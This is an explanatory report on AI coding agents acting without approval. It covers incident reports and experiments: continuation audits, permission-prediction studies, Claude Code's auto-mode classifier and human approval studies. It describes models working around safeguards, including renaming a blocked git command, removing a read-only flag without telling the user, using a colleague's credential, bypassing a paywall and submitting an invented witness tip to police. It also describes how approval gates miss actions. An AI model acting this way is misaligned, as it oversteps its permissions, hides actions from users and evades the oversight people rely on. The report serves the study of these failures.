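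On the model side, Anthropic now includes the simulated scenarios in its standard tests before release. It found no single cause in its training, but it did find a decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and on these the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Training for the second left out these tasks and also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable and evaluations at the time showed only a small difference in alignment.

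Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more training of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This is fairly good evidence that training can improve judgment. A company might still neglect such training because people like an agent that gets on with the job.

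Anthropic still believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That supports guards as the first remedy, but the models' judgment also matters, because the isolation failed and the outcome then depended on what the models chose to do.

### Whether the tests say anything about ordinary use

Anthropic points out that testers in these exercises had told the models to attack something, without the safeguards of released products, and it thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. It found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents. The classifier gate in Claude Code would probably have stopped two. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the gate was instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity.

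The reply is convincing for long attacks on outside companies but less so for smaller violations, because models also worked around limits when nobody had asked them to attack anything. The sandbox test on ordinary coding work had already suggested this, and in October Anthropic disclosed cases on real websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the earlier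 incidents. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't report how many incidents there were or what share of runs they appeared in, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it reached a page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description", although the site contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report, says that the model's instructions barred logins, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the submission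 only on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the police called the delay unacceptable.

A person given the same instructions is unlikely to have concluded that inventing a witness statement was allowed. The model therefore clearly failed to predict what would be approved, even though no one had instructed it to attack. The request for "example tasks" may have led it to treat a real form as practice material, but that is a guess. A guard that blocked every form on live websites would have stopped the tip, but also many of the harmless tasks the test was meant to produce.

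Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) reports that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic, got past a paywall on a Georgia state website and retrieved vote counts, which nobody had asked it to do. The harm was small, because the state sells these totals to anyone and Claude did not access individual voter records. But the reply about attack exercises doesn't apply here, because Claude was doing ordinary work, not being tested.

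Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Rijo reports that the company says its new tooling blocked every case it described, but this was an easy test because the company already knew about those cases. The suspension would not have stopped the Georgia query, because it covers only evaluations and the query came from a project that needed the web to collect public data.

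## Experiments on how well models predict approval

Case reports show that models sometimes misjudge what people would approve, and experiments can measure how often. Two studies from November 2025 asked people which requests for personal data they would allow and checked whether a model could predict their answers. A study from November 2026 came closer to a coding agent's work by putting models in the middle of real programming sessions and recording what they did.

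### Predicting from past decisions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the US to imagine they were training a personal assistant and to decide what data it could share. For example, a user might ask for last year's tax filing details, which would involve sending their Social Security number to the tax tool. The participant could choose to always share the number, share it once, refuse once or always refuse. A quarter of these questions included data that the task didn't need.

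The researchers then combined two ways of predicting the answers. Collaborative filtering, which shops use to recommend products, predicts a user's answer to a request from the answers of people who made similar decisions on other requests. The other method gives a language model the user's age range, education, attitude to privacy and past decisions, and asks it to predict the user's decision on a new request and give a confidence score. The combined version also gives the language model the predictions from collaborative filtering, but only the confident ones. To test it, the researchers split the questions into five groups and predicted the answers in each group from those in the other four.

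The combined predictor matched 85.1% of the answers, only slightly more than collaborative filtering alone (83.3%) or the language model alone (84.4%). It matched 66.9% without any past decisions and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries. When its confidence score was high, it was right 94.4% of the time, but these cases made up only 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

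Users chose to share in about 69% of the decisions in the test, so a program that always shared would have matched more answers than the predictor did without any history. Such a program would be useless as a safeguard, since it would share everything the user wanted to keep private. The researchers scored only the "always" and "never" answers, but on average more than half of the answers were for one occasion only. People wanted to be asked again about those requests, which are probably harder to predict.

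With a full history, the predictor would have shared 15.2% of the data that users refused to share. Wu and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but for a safeguard it is the false negative rate, because the safeguard would miss these unwanted actions. Users had refused 7.2% of the requests that the predictor granted. Under the act-or-ask rule from the theory section, granting these requests without asking is better on average only if a wrong grant is less than about 14 times as bad as a question. In the branch example, a wrong deletion was 50 times as bad as a question even with a perfect backup.

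Accuracy also varied between people. It was above 90% for about a third of users, but only 49% for one person who shared freely with travel and health tools and usually refused to share with financial and shopping ones. When the predictor had mostly seen this user's decisions about one group of tools, it seems to have applied them to the other.

### Predicting from a written statement

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tried a method that needs no record of past decisions. They asked 307 people in the UK and the US to describe in their own words how they felt about sharing personal information, which typically took about eight minutes. Each person then decided whether various phone apps could use their location, contacts, camera and so on. Some requests named only the app and the permission, while others also described what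 the user was doing at the time. The researchers gave the same requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with and without the person's statement, and compared its decisions with 14,682 human ones.

The model matched the person's decision 66.49% of the time without the statement and 70.42% with it. The statement mainly made the model more cautious. With it, the model granted something the person had denied in 10.4% of decisions, down from 16.4%, and denied something the person had allowed in 19.2%, up from 17.2%.

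Individual results varied widely around this small average gain. Agreement rose by 55 percentage points for one person and fell by 33 for another. The people who gained most tended to have firm, simple views, such as granting every app whatever it requests. Some of those whose agreement fell had made choices that contradicted what they wrote. A model that relies on such a person's statement will predict their choices badly, even if it understands the statement well.

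The result is much lower than the 85.1% in the other study, but both models beat a simple baseline by a similar margin. People denied about 56% of the phone requests, so a program that always refused would have matched their answers that often. The personalized model beat that by about 15 percentage points, and the predictor that Wu and colleagues built beat a program that always shared by about 16.

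The studies differ on how much a few past decisions help. When Groschupp and colleagues added eight of the person's own decisions to the statement, agreement fell by about one point. Perhaps the statement already contained most of the information in those examples.

They also looked for confidence thresholds at which the model could safely decide alone. When it could grant a request only at 100% confidence but deny one at 50%, it handled 64.3% of requests and never granted anything the person had denied. However, its denials alone made up about 64% of all requests, so it must have denied nearly everything it handled. People had wanted to allow 30% of those requests. A model that can refuse but almost never grant has the same strengths and drawbacks as a strict permission.

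### Why deletions may be harder to predict

Both studies are about access to data and didn't test destructive actions. Participants read an accurate description of each request, whereas the agents in several of the case reports were wrong about what they were deleting. Whether a user would approve a deletion also depends on facts that no record of preferences contains, such as whether a colleague still needs a branch.

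Groschupp and colleagues point out that an agent has a full description of the user's task, which gives it more context than a bare permission request and might improve agreement. The newer tests of coding agents provide this context, but they measure what the model does rather than what it predicts.

### Continuing real coding sessions

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) used 100 real Claude Code sessions from a public collection. For each session, one language model picked a natural stopping point. The model under test then took over as the agent for up to three exchanges, while another model, the auditor, played the user and made up the output of the agent's commands. A judge model read the whole transcript but scored only what happened after the stopping point.

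The auditor steered each session toward one of three situations:

- The user asks only "how" or "why" questions, such as why some code is slow, and never asks for a change.
- The user asks the agent to upload code and open a pull request, a proposal to merge it. The server rejects the user's credential, but a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file.
- The user asks for a feature that requires editing a particular file, and the system reports that the file is read-only.

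Across the three models, this came to 900 audits. Lim and Neo then reran the read-only situation with a rule in the project's instruction file against editing read-only files or changing their permissions.

| What the agent did | Lowest and highest rate among the models | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files when the user had only asked questions | 6% and 31% | Kimi K3 |
| Used the colleague's credential | 1% and 6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
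| Got past the read-only protection | 87% and 94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Got past it despite the written rule | 0% and 13% | Kimi K3 |

A read-only file may have the wrong setting, and many developers would be glad if the agent fixed it, so the very high rates for the read-only file don't mean that nine in ten of these actions were unapproved. Some runs are harder to excuse. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra failed to change the permission, found that the file also had a flag that blocked changes, correctly concluded that the protection was deliberate, and removed the flag. It then worked through about sixty more messages without telling the user.

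The written rule removes most of the ambiguity. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, so their earlier behavior probably came from misreading the situation. Kimi K3 still got past the protection in 13 of 100 sessions. (A later section compares prompts that state the allowed scope with prompts that don't.)

The rate for questions may overstate the problem. A person checked ten of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with three, each time because the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Those verdicts were correct under the judge's rule, which counted any edit, but many users wouldn't mind an extra comment. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 15%, about half of Kimi K3's.

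The credential rate, by contrast, is probably too low, because in some sessions the agent never found the colleague's credential and so could not misuse it. In one session where DeepSeek V4 Pro did use it, the simulated user objected that the pull request would notify the colleague and appear to be her work. The user asked whether the agent could close the request or should leave it alone, and the agent used the colleague's account again to close it.

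### Wrong predictions, ignored limits and questions not asked

An agent can take an unapproved action because it wrongly predicts that the user would approve, because it correctly predicts that the user would refuse but acts anyway, or because it is unsure and doesn't ask. These failures need different remedies, but a count of unapproved actions may not distinguish between them.

When a user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible a change was, the model made it and replied that the change was fully feasible. It gave no sign of considering that the user might only want an answer. Better user modeling could help, because people who ask about feasibility often haven't decided whether to go ahead.

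In one session with the written rule, Kimi K3 acknowledged that the project had told it not to modify the file, then wrote "I need to work around it" and tried several tricks with Git. Better prediction would not have helped, because the model had already stated the limit correctly. Lim and Neo also cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, in which a safeguard blocked the model from running Git and the model got around it by giving the command another name. Training can make this less common, but agents that ignore limits they know about are the clearest reason to enforce limits outside the model. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found that they could forecast unauthorized actions well from open models' internal activations just before an action, but monitors that read the models' written plans did about as well.

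Kimi K3 also acted without asking. When a user asked whether there was a better way to organize some software builds, the model wrote that this was a question but "might be inviting a solution", considered that the user might want only an explanation, and then edited the file. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that "switching accounts might be risky" just before it switched to the colleague's account. Both models had identified the uncertainty, and one question to the user would have resolved it in each case.

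To ask at the right time, an agent needs a useful confidence estimate, and a more accurate model doesn't necessarily provide one. In the phone study, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of people on 86% of the requests and GPT-4o on 80%. But GPT-4o was more confident on requests where more people shared its view, while GPT-4.1's confidence averaged 97% and was unrelated to how many people agreed with it. An agent that used GPT-4.1 and asked only when its confidence was low would rarely ask, even about requests on which people were evenly divided.

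### Training models to protect the user's work

Developers can also train a model to act more carefully without having it explicitly predict anyone's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a method for preventing one common accident. A user may edit a project's files while an agent is working on them. OpenAI had noticed its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such edits.

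OpenAI trained agents not to revert users' edits through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. During training, a second model simulated the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent earned a reward if it finished without reverting them. OpenAI then measured how well each model preserved users' changes and avoided other destructive actions.

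OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives scores for four models, where 1 is perfect: 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex, 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Scores rose with each model, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the simulated user. The models differed in many other ways, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored almost the same as its predecessor after the same kind of training. Even with a score of 0.76, GPT-5.2-Codex still fails often on the test, although the test may concentrate on difficult situations that are rare in ordinary work.

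The training is also narrow, because an agent can learn to leave recent edits alone without learning to estimate what its user wants. In the branch example, nobody has just edited the old branches, so this training might not protect them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes an addition that deals more directly with uncertainty, an instruction in the command-line version of Codex for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before it continues.

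Anthropic's training experiments with Mythos 5, described in the previous section, dealt with impossible tasks rather than edits. Training for the released version also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. This penalty is reasonable if users find the questions annoying, but it could also teach a model not to ask when it should.

Training for longer tasks may make overeagerness worse. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 model was excessively proactive and sometimes made unexpected decisions when it hit a minor problem or an ambiguous request. According to Lim and Neo, the suspected cause is its training on long tasks. An agent that has learned to keep going for hours has presumably learned to get past many small obstacles, and it may also try to get past those put there on purpose.

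### Rates from one model generation to the next

Newer models have not improved steadily. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 in agentic coding tasks, although the rates remained low. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) cites figures from the system card showing that the rate of destructive behavior in an internal simulation rose from 0.003% for GPT-5.5 to 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's explanation was that Sol tended to assume it could do anything the user had not "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

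That assumption predicts approval poorly, because users can't list everything they would object to. Lim and Neo cite an example from the same card in which a user asked Sol only to keep a job running, and Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart it. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi called avoiding accidental destruction "a scary place to see performance going backwards", but approved of OpenAI's decision to build the protection into the model rather than rely on prompts.

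Some of the real damage was accidental. OpenAI confirmed a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files while running with full access and no sandbox. The Decoder reports that the model meant to redirect a setting to a temporary folder but wiped the user's home folder instead, which OpenAI called an honest mistake. Better approval prediction would hardly have helped, since the model never meant to delete those files, but a sandbox would normally have prevented the deletion.

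GPT-6 Astra reversed at least part of the decline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within its authorized scope. These results don't show that Astra is back at GPT-5.5's level, because the flags cover more than destructive actions, and halving a rate that had risen sixfold would still leave it at three times its original level.

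The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not continue the improvement, and OpenAI shelved it before its planned release. Fayyazi and colleagues quote OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". The decision suggests that OpenAI now treats this kind of judgment as a condition for release.

Anthropic's recent system cards also report mixed results. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions and behaved slightly worse in alignment tests than the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses). These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the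 model's own. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

| Model | What the developer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | Score for avoiding destructive actions | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | The same score | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | The same score | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | The same score | 0.76 |
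| GPT-5.5 | Destructive behavior in simulation | 0.003%, according to Vaughan |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Destructive behavior in simulation | 0.019%, according to Vaughan |
| GPT-6 Astra | Flags for serious misaligned behavior in simulated coding tasks | About half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Certain unwanted actions in monitored use | Fewer than 0.01% of completions |

These measures are too different to rank the companies. The very low percentages can also mislead, because they are calculated over a lot of work in which nothing could have gone wrong. Suppose that 0.019% is a share of all tasks, and only one task in 1,000 gives the model a chance to destroy something. The model would then destroy something in about one in five of those tasks. A rate per completion can mislead too, because an agent may need 200 completions for one task. If each completion has a 0.01% chance of an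 unwanted action, about 2% of such tasks will include one.

It would be more useful to report errors as a share of the deletions a model proposed, with separate figures for files it had just created and files that belonged to the user.

The companies also draw different conclusions about where to put their effort. OpenAI says it relies mainly on the model's alignment to prevent misaligned behavior and treats monitoring as an extra layer, whereas Anthropic recommends containing the agent first and steering the model second. The difference is smaller in practice, because OpenAI also monitors every use of Astra in which the model calls tools.

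### Tests that models recognize

Models may behave better when they suspect a test, which would make these rates too low. Lim and Neo used real sessions to reduce this problem. They had a judge compare transcripts with real ones and pick the more realistic one. The judge chose the continued sessions 42% of the time and the original recordings 43%, so it could hardly tell them apart. It chose transcripts from scenarios invented entirely by an auditor 29% of the time.

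Only five of the 900 transcripts mention a suspicion of being tested, and the model was unsure in all five. This is reassuring, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. This evidence may also weaken as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so a lack of written suspicion is weaker evidence for Astra than for older models.

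Realistic transcripts also have limits. Every session began with Claude as the agent, but none of the three tested models was Claude, and a model might behave differently if it notices that another model wrote its earlier messages. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both auditor and judge, so it may have treated DeepSeek V4 Pro differently from the others. The command output was invented, so the models never faced the kinds of details of a real computer that caused several of the accidents in the case reports.

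### Answers that people change

The human answers that researchers use as the standard are unreliable too. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of the personalized model's decisions and the reasons it gave. In 611 cases, the model's decision to allow or deny a request differed from the person's original answer. After reading the reasons, people sided with the model in 49% of these cases and against it in 42%, and were unsure about the rest. They were much more willing to accept the model's decision when it was stricter than their own.

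If many of the original answers were careless, the model's 70.42% understates how well it serves people. But the researchers can't tell whether the model's reasons were correct or merely persuasive. This matters because whether an action counts as unapproved depends on what the user would have said if asked. If the agent's explanation can change that answer, an agent can gain approval for a bad action by arguing well for it.

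People's survey answers also differ from their choices in daily life. Some participants checked which permissions they had granted on their own phones, and they allowed only 77% of these in the survey. A model that copied the survey answers perfectly would have refused nearly a quarter of the permissions these participants had actually granted. They may have granted permissions on their phones without much thought, or a survey about an imaginary assistant may have made them more cautious than usual.

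People also disagree most about some of the things that matter most to an agent. Wu and colleagues found that nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history, while answers about account credentials were split almost evenly. The PocketOS agent used a credential it had found in an unrelated file. An agent in that position can learn very little from what other users would allow, so it has to ask its own user unless it already knows that user's view.

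## Experiments on who approves: people, classifiers and standing rules

When an agent asks before acting, users can approve a dangerous command without reading it, so developers have begun to give the decision to a second model or to rules that users write in advance. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often these approvers stop the actions they should stop. Many tested Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to approve or block actions and became the product's default that year.

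### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts. In the design that Anthropic describes, each action the agent proposes goes through up to three steps:

1. Claude Code compares the action with the user's own rules and with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search. If one of them covers the action, the decision is made. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
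2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review.
3. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage blocks an action, the second gives the model the same text and asks it to reason carefully before deciding.

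The classifier reads mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the output of earlier commands because an attacker could plant instructions there. It also removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the explanations and outputs, it did worse on overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

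The classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In the current version, Anthropic divides the blocking rules into hard and soft ones. Users can't override a hard rule, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, through anything they write in the conversation. They can override a soft rule by describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server, but "clean up the repo" does not. According to Anthropic's documentation, "you can force-push" isn't enough either, because the user hasn't said which branch.

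Users can also set limits in the conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier applies them until the user lifts them. But it finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. For a limit that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action outright.

After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Nobody can answer in an unattended run, so Claude Code used to end the run, but now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the classifier judges some actions that a question to the user could have settled.

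### Blocked harmless actions and missed dangerous ones

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. It also tested auto mode on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or Anthropic had flagged afterwards. Auto mode missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

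Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them are dangerous. At these rates, auto mode blocks about 40 harmless actions and lets three or four dangerous ones through. About 70% of its blocks are false alarms, but most of them cause little disruption because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. In the example, the second stage therefore avoids about 810 needless blocks but lets about two more dangerous actions through. A good backup allows a more lenient gate like this, because it reduces the loss from each dangerous action. With the perfect backup from the theory section, that loss is 50 minutes, and the second stage is worthwhile if a needless block wastes more than about 8 seconds. Without a backup, the loss is 10,000 minutes, and a needless block would have to waste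 more than about 26 minutes.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loose remark as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the classifier counted this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

Here the gate failed because its classifier wrongly predicted what would be approved. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

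The classifier does better when the request contains the limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the action.

OpenAI has a similar gate for Codex. It reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, so it makes far fewer decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The gate reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

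OpenAI's gate denied 90.3% of a set of overeager actions, but OpenAI had constructed these cases, so the result doesn't show that its gate is better than Anthropic's. The gate also approved 99.1% of a set of real requests that users had approved. If some of those users approved without reading, a few of the gate's approvals were mistakes.

### Requests that leave the scope open

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently and got much worse results. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the targets, the blast radius or the level of risk unclear. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones.

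Auto mode missed some unsafe actions because edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions, skip the classifier. In tasks about cleaning up build files, the usual command was sometimes unavailable, so the agent edited the files that recorded what existed. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions in these tasks. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

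Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to their workload, which used deliberately ambiguous requests. That explanation is reasonable, and it means the test measures auto mode on hard cases rather than average ones. If all 20 dangerous actions in the earlier example had come from requests this vague, about 16 would have passed. A team that writes "clean up old branches" should expect worse protection than one that names the branches.

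*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the test on the blog Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, lists branch cleanup as one of the four kinds of task. When the researchers made the setting riskier, the share of safe actions that auto mode blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier apparently reacts strongly to signs of danger even when the user has authorized the action. A Claude model labeled the actions as safe or unsafe and people checked its labels, so the rates also depend on how the model and the reviewers interpreted the vague requests.

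Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and added rules. One rule blocks Claude from deleting a resource that holds data unless Claude created it in that session or the user named it. These changes may have lowered the miss rate for shell commands. Most edits inside the project still skip the classifier.

### The study of 1,053 testers

A gate that misses some dangerous actions can still be an improvement if people miss more. To test whether people do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in a permission prompt. Approving it had no effect, because the study changed only the text on the screen.

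The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

Approval fatigue explains this decline but not the low starting point. The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions would have helped only a little.

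The two approvers also tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Having a person check whatever the classifier let through would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943. The commands that got past auto mode may have looked less alarming.

In the theory section's terms, a tester late in a session has a detection rate of about 0.05. With a perfect backup, an agent that is more than 60% sure of approval would then gain nothing by asking this tester a question that takes a minute of their time.

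The result should be treated with caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study when it changed the default, so it had an interest in a test that auto mode would pass. A classifier with a long list of forbidden actions is also better suited to the study's clearly dangerous commands than to the vague cases that Ji and colleagues used. Anthropic's article gives no false positive rate for the testers or auto mode in this study, and a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let 11% of the commands through. The 89% may well overstate how auto mode would perform in ordinary work, but this kind of bias is less likely to explain why people stopped so few obviously dangerous commands.

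A stronger objection is that the testers had no stake in the code. They were working in someone else's test environment, where a deleted folder would not affect them. Some may have approved the command because they assumed nothing real could break, much as the Claude models did in the exercises described earlier.

But developers with real projects also skim prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others, so knowing the danger is evidently not enough to prevent skimming. The survey relies on self-reports, and someone who skims might still notice a blatant deletion, so it supports the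 direction of Anthropic's result but not a figure as low as 13.6%.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is consistent with the study if people read a few important requests more carefully than a long series of routine ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of permission prompts. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

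### Standing rules and the "ask" option

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions around a trip. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's bank transactions to help with a budget.

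One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model reviewed each action, allowed eight, and passed the other ten to the person. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Model review first | Standing rules |
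|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing the rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. The difference from case-by-case approval remains statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from model review does not. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment, but the result is similar without them.

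The rules blocked little overreach because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of it came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why this group approved so many prompts. People who strongly objected to one kind of action could choose "never" and stop seeing prompts about it, which would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts. But if every "never" counts as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, the rate is still about 60%, well above the first group's 40%. Perhaps people relaxed once they had written rules, although they didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups.

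The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 that the tasks required. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, but just 10 of 35 people chose one. People couldn't have known in advance that it would block nothing the tasks required, so "ask" may have looked like the cautious choice.

Some of the approved overreach was probably harmless. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and most of them probably didn't mind the call even though the task didn't require it.

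Other approvals look more like mistakes. Before the simulated day, participants said which kinds of action they would never want. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts were for actions of a kind the person had ruled out, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or approved without thinking about it.

Model review also depended on the participants, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to them and they approved 46%. If the model had blocked actions instead of asking about them, as Claude Code's classifier does, it would have stopped all seven, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport.

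### Why people did better in Yan's study

In Yan's study, people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

The wording of the prompts probably matters more than a lack of stake, which can't be the whole reason because nobody in Yan's study risked real money or data either. Yan described each action in plain language and named the amount, the recipient or the data. Understanding "Read your private messages" takes no expertise, while a shell command can take real effort to interpret, even for a programmer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in current products show just the raw command on one line.

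Such a prompt may not contain the information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 problem reports to prompts that showed a command but not its effects on files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Yan's participants also had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. Supervising the assistant was their only task, it took about 11 minutes, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so they had a reason to stay alert. The testers' situation was much more like ordinary work with a coding agent. They were trying to get coding work done and met one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones.

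For actions the user can undo, Yan suggests showing a short countdown instead of asking for approval. The action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This resembles Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, and it would leave the user's attention for actions that can't be reversed.

### Showing the approver what a command does

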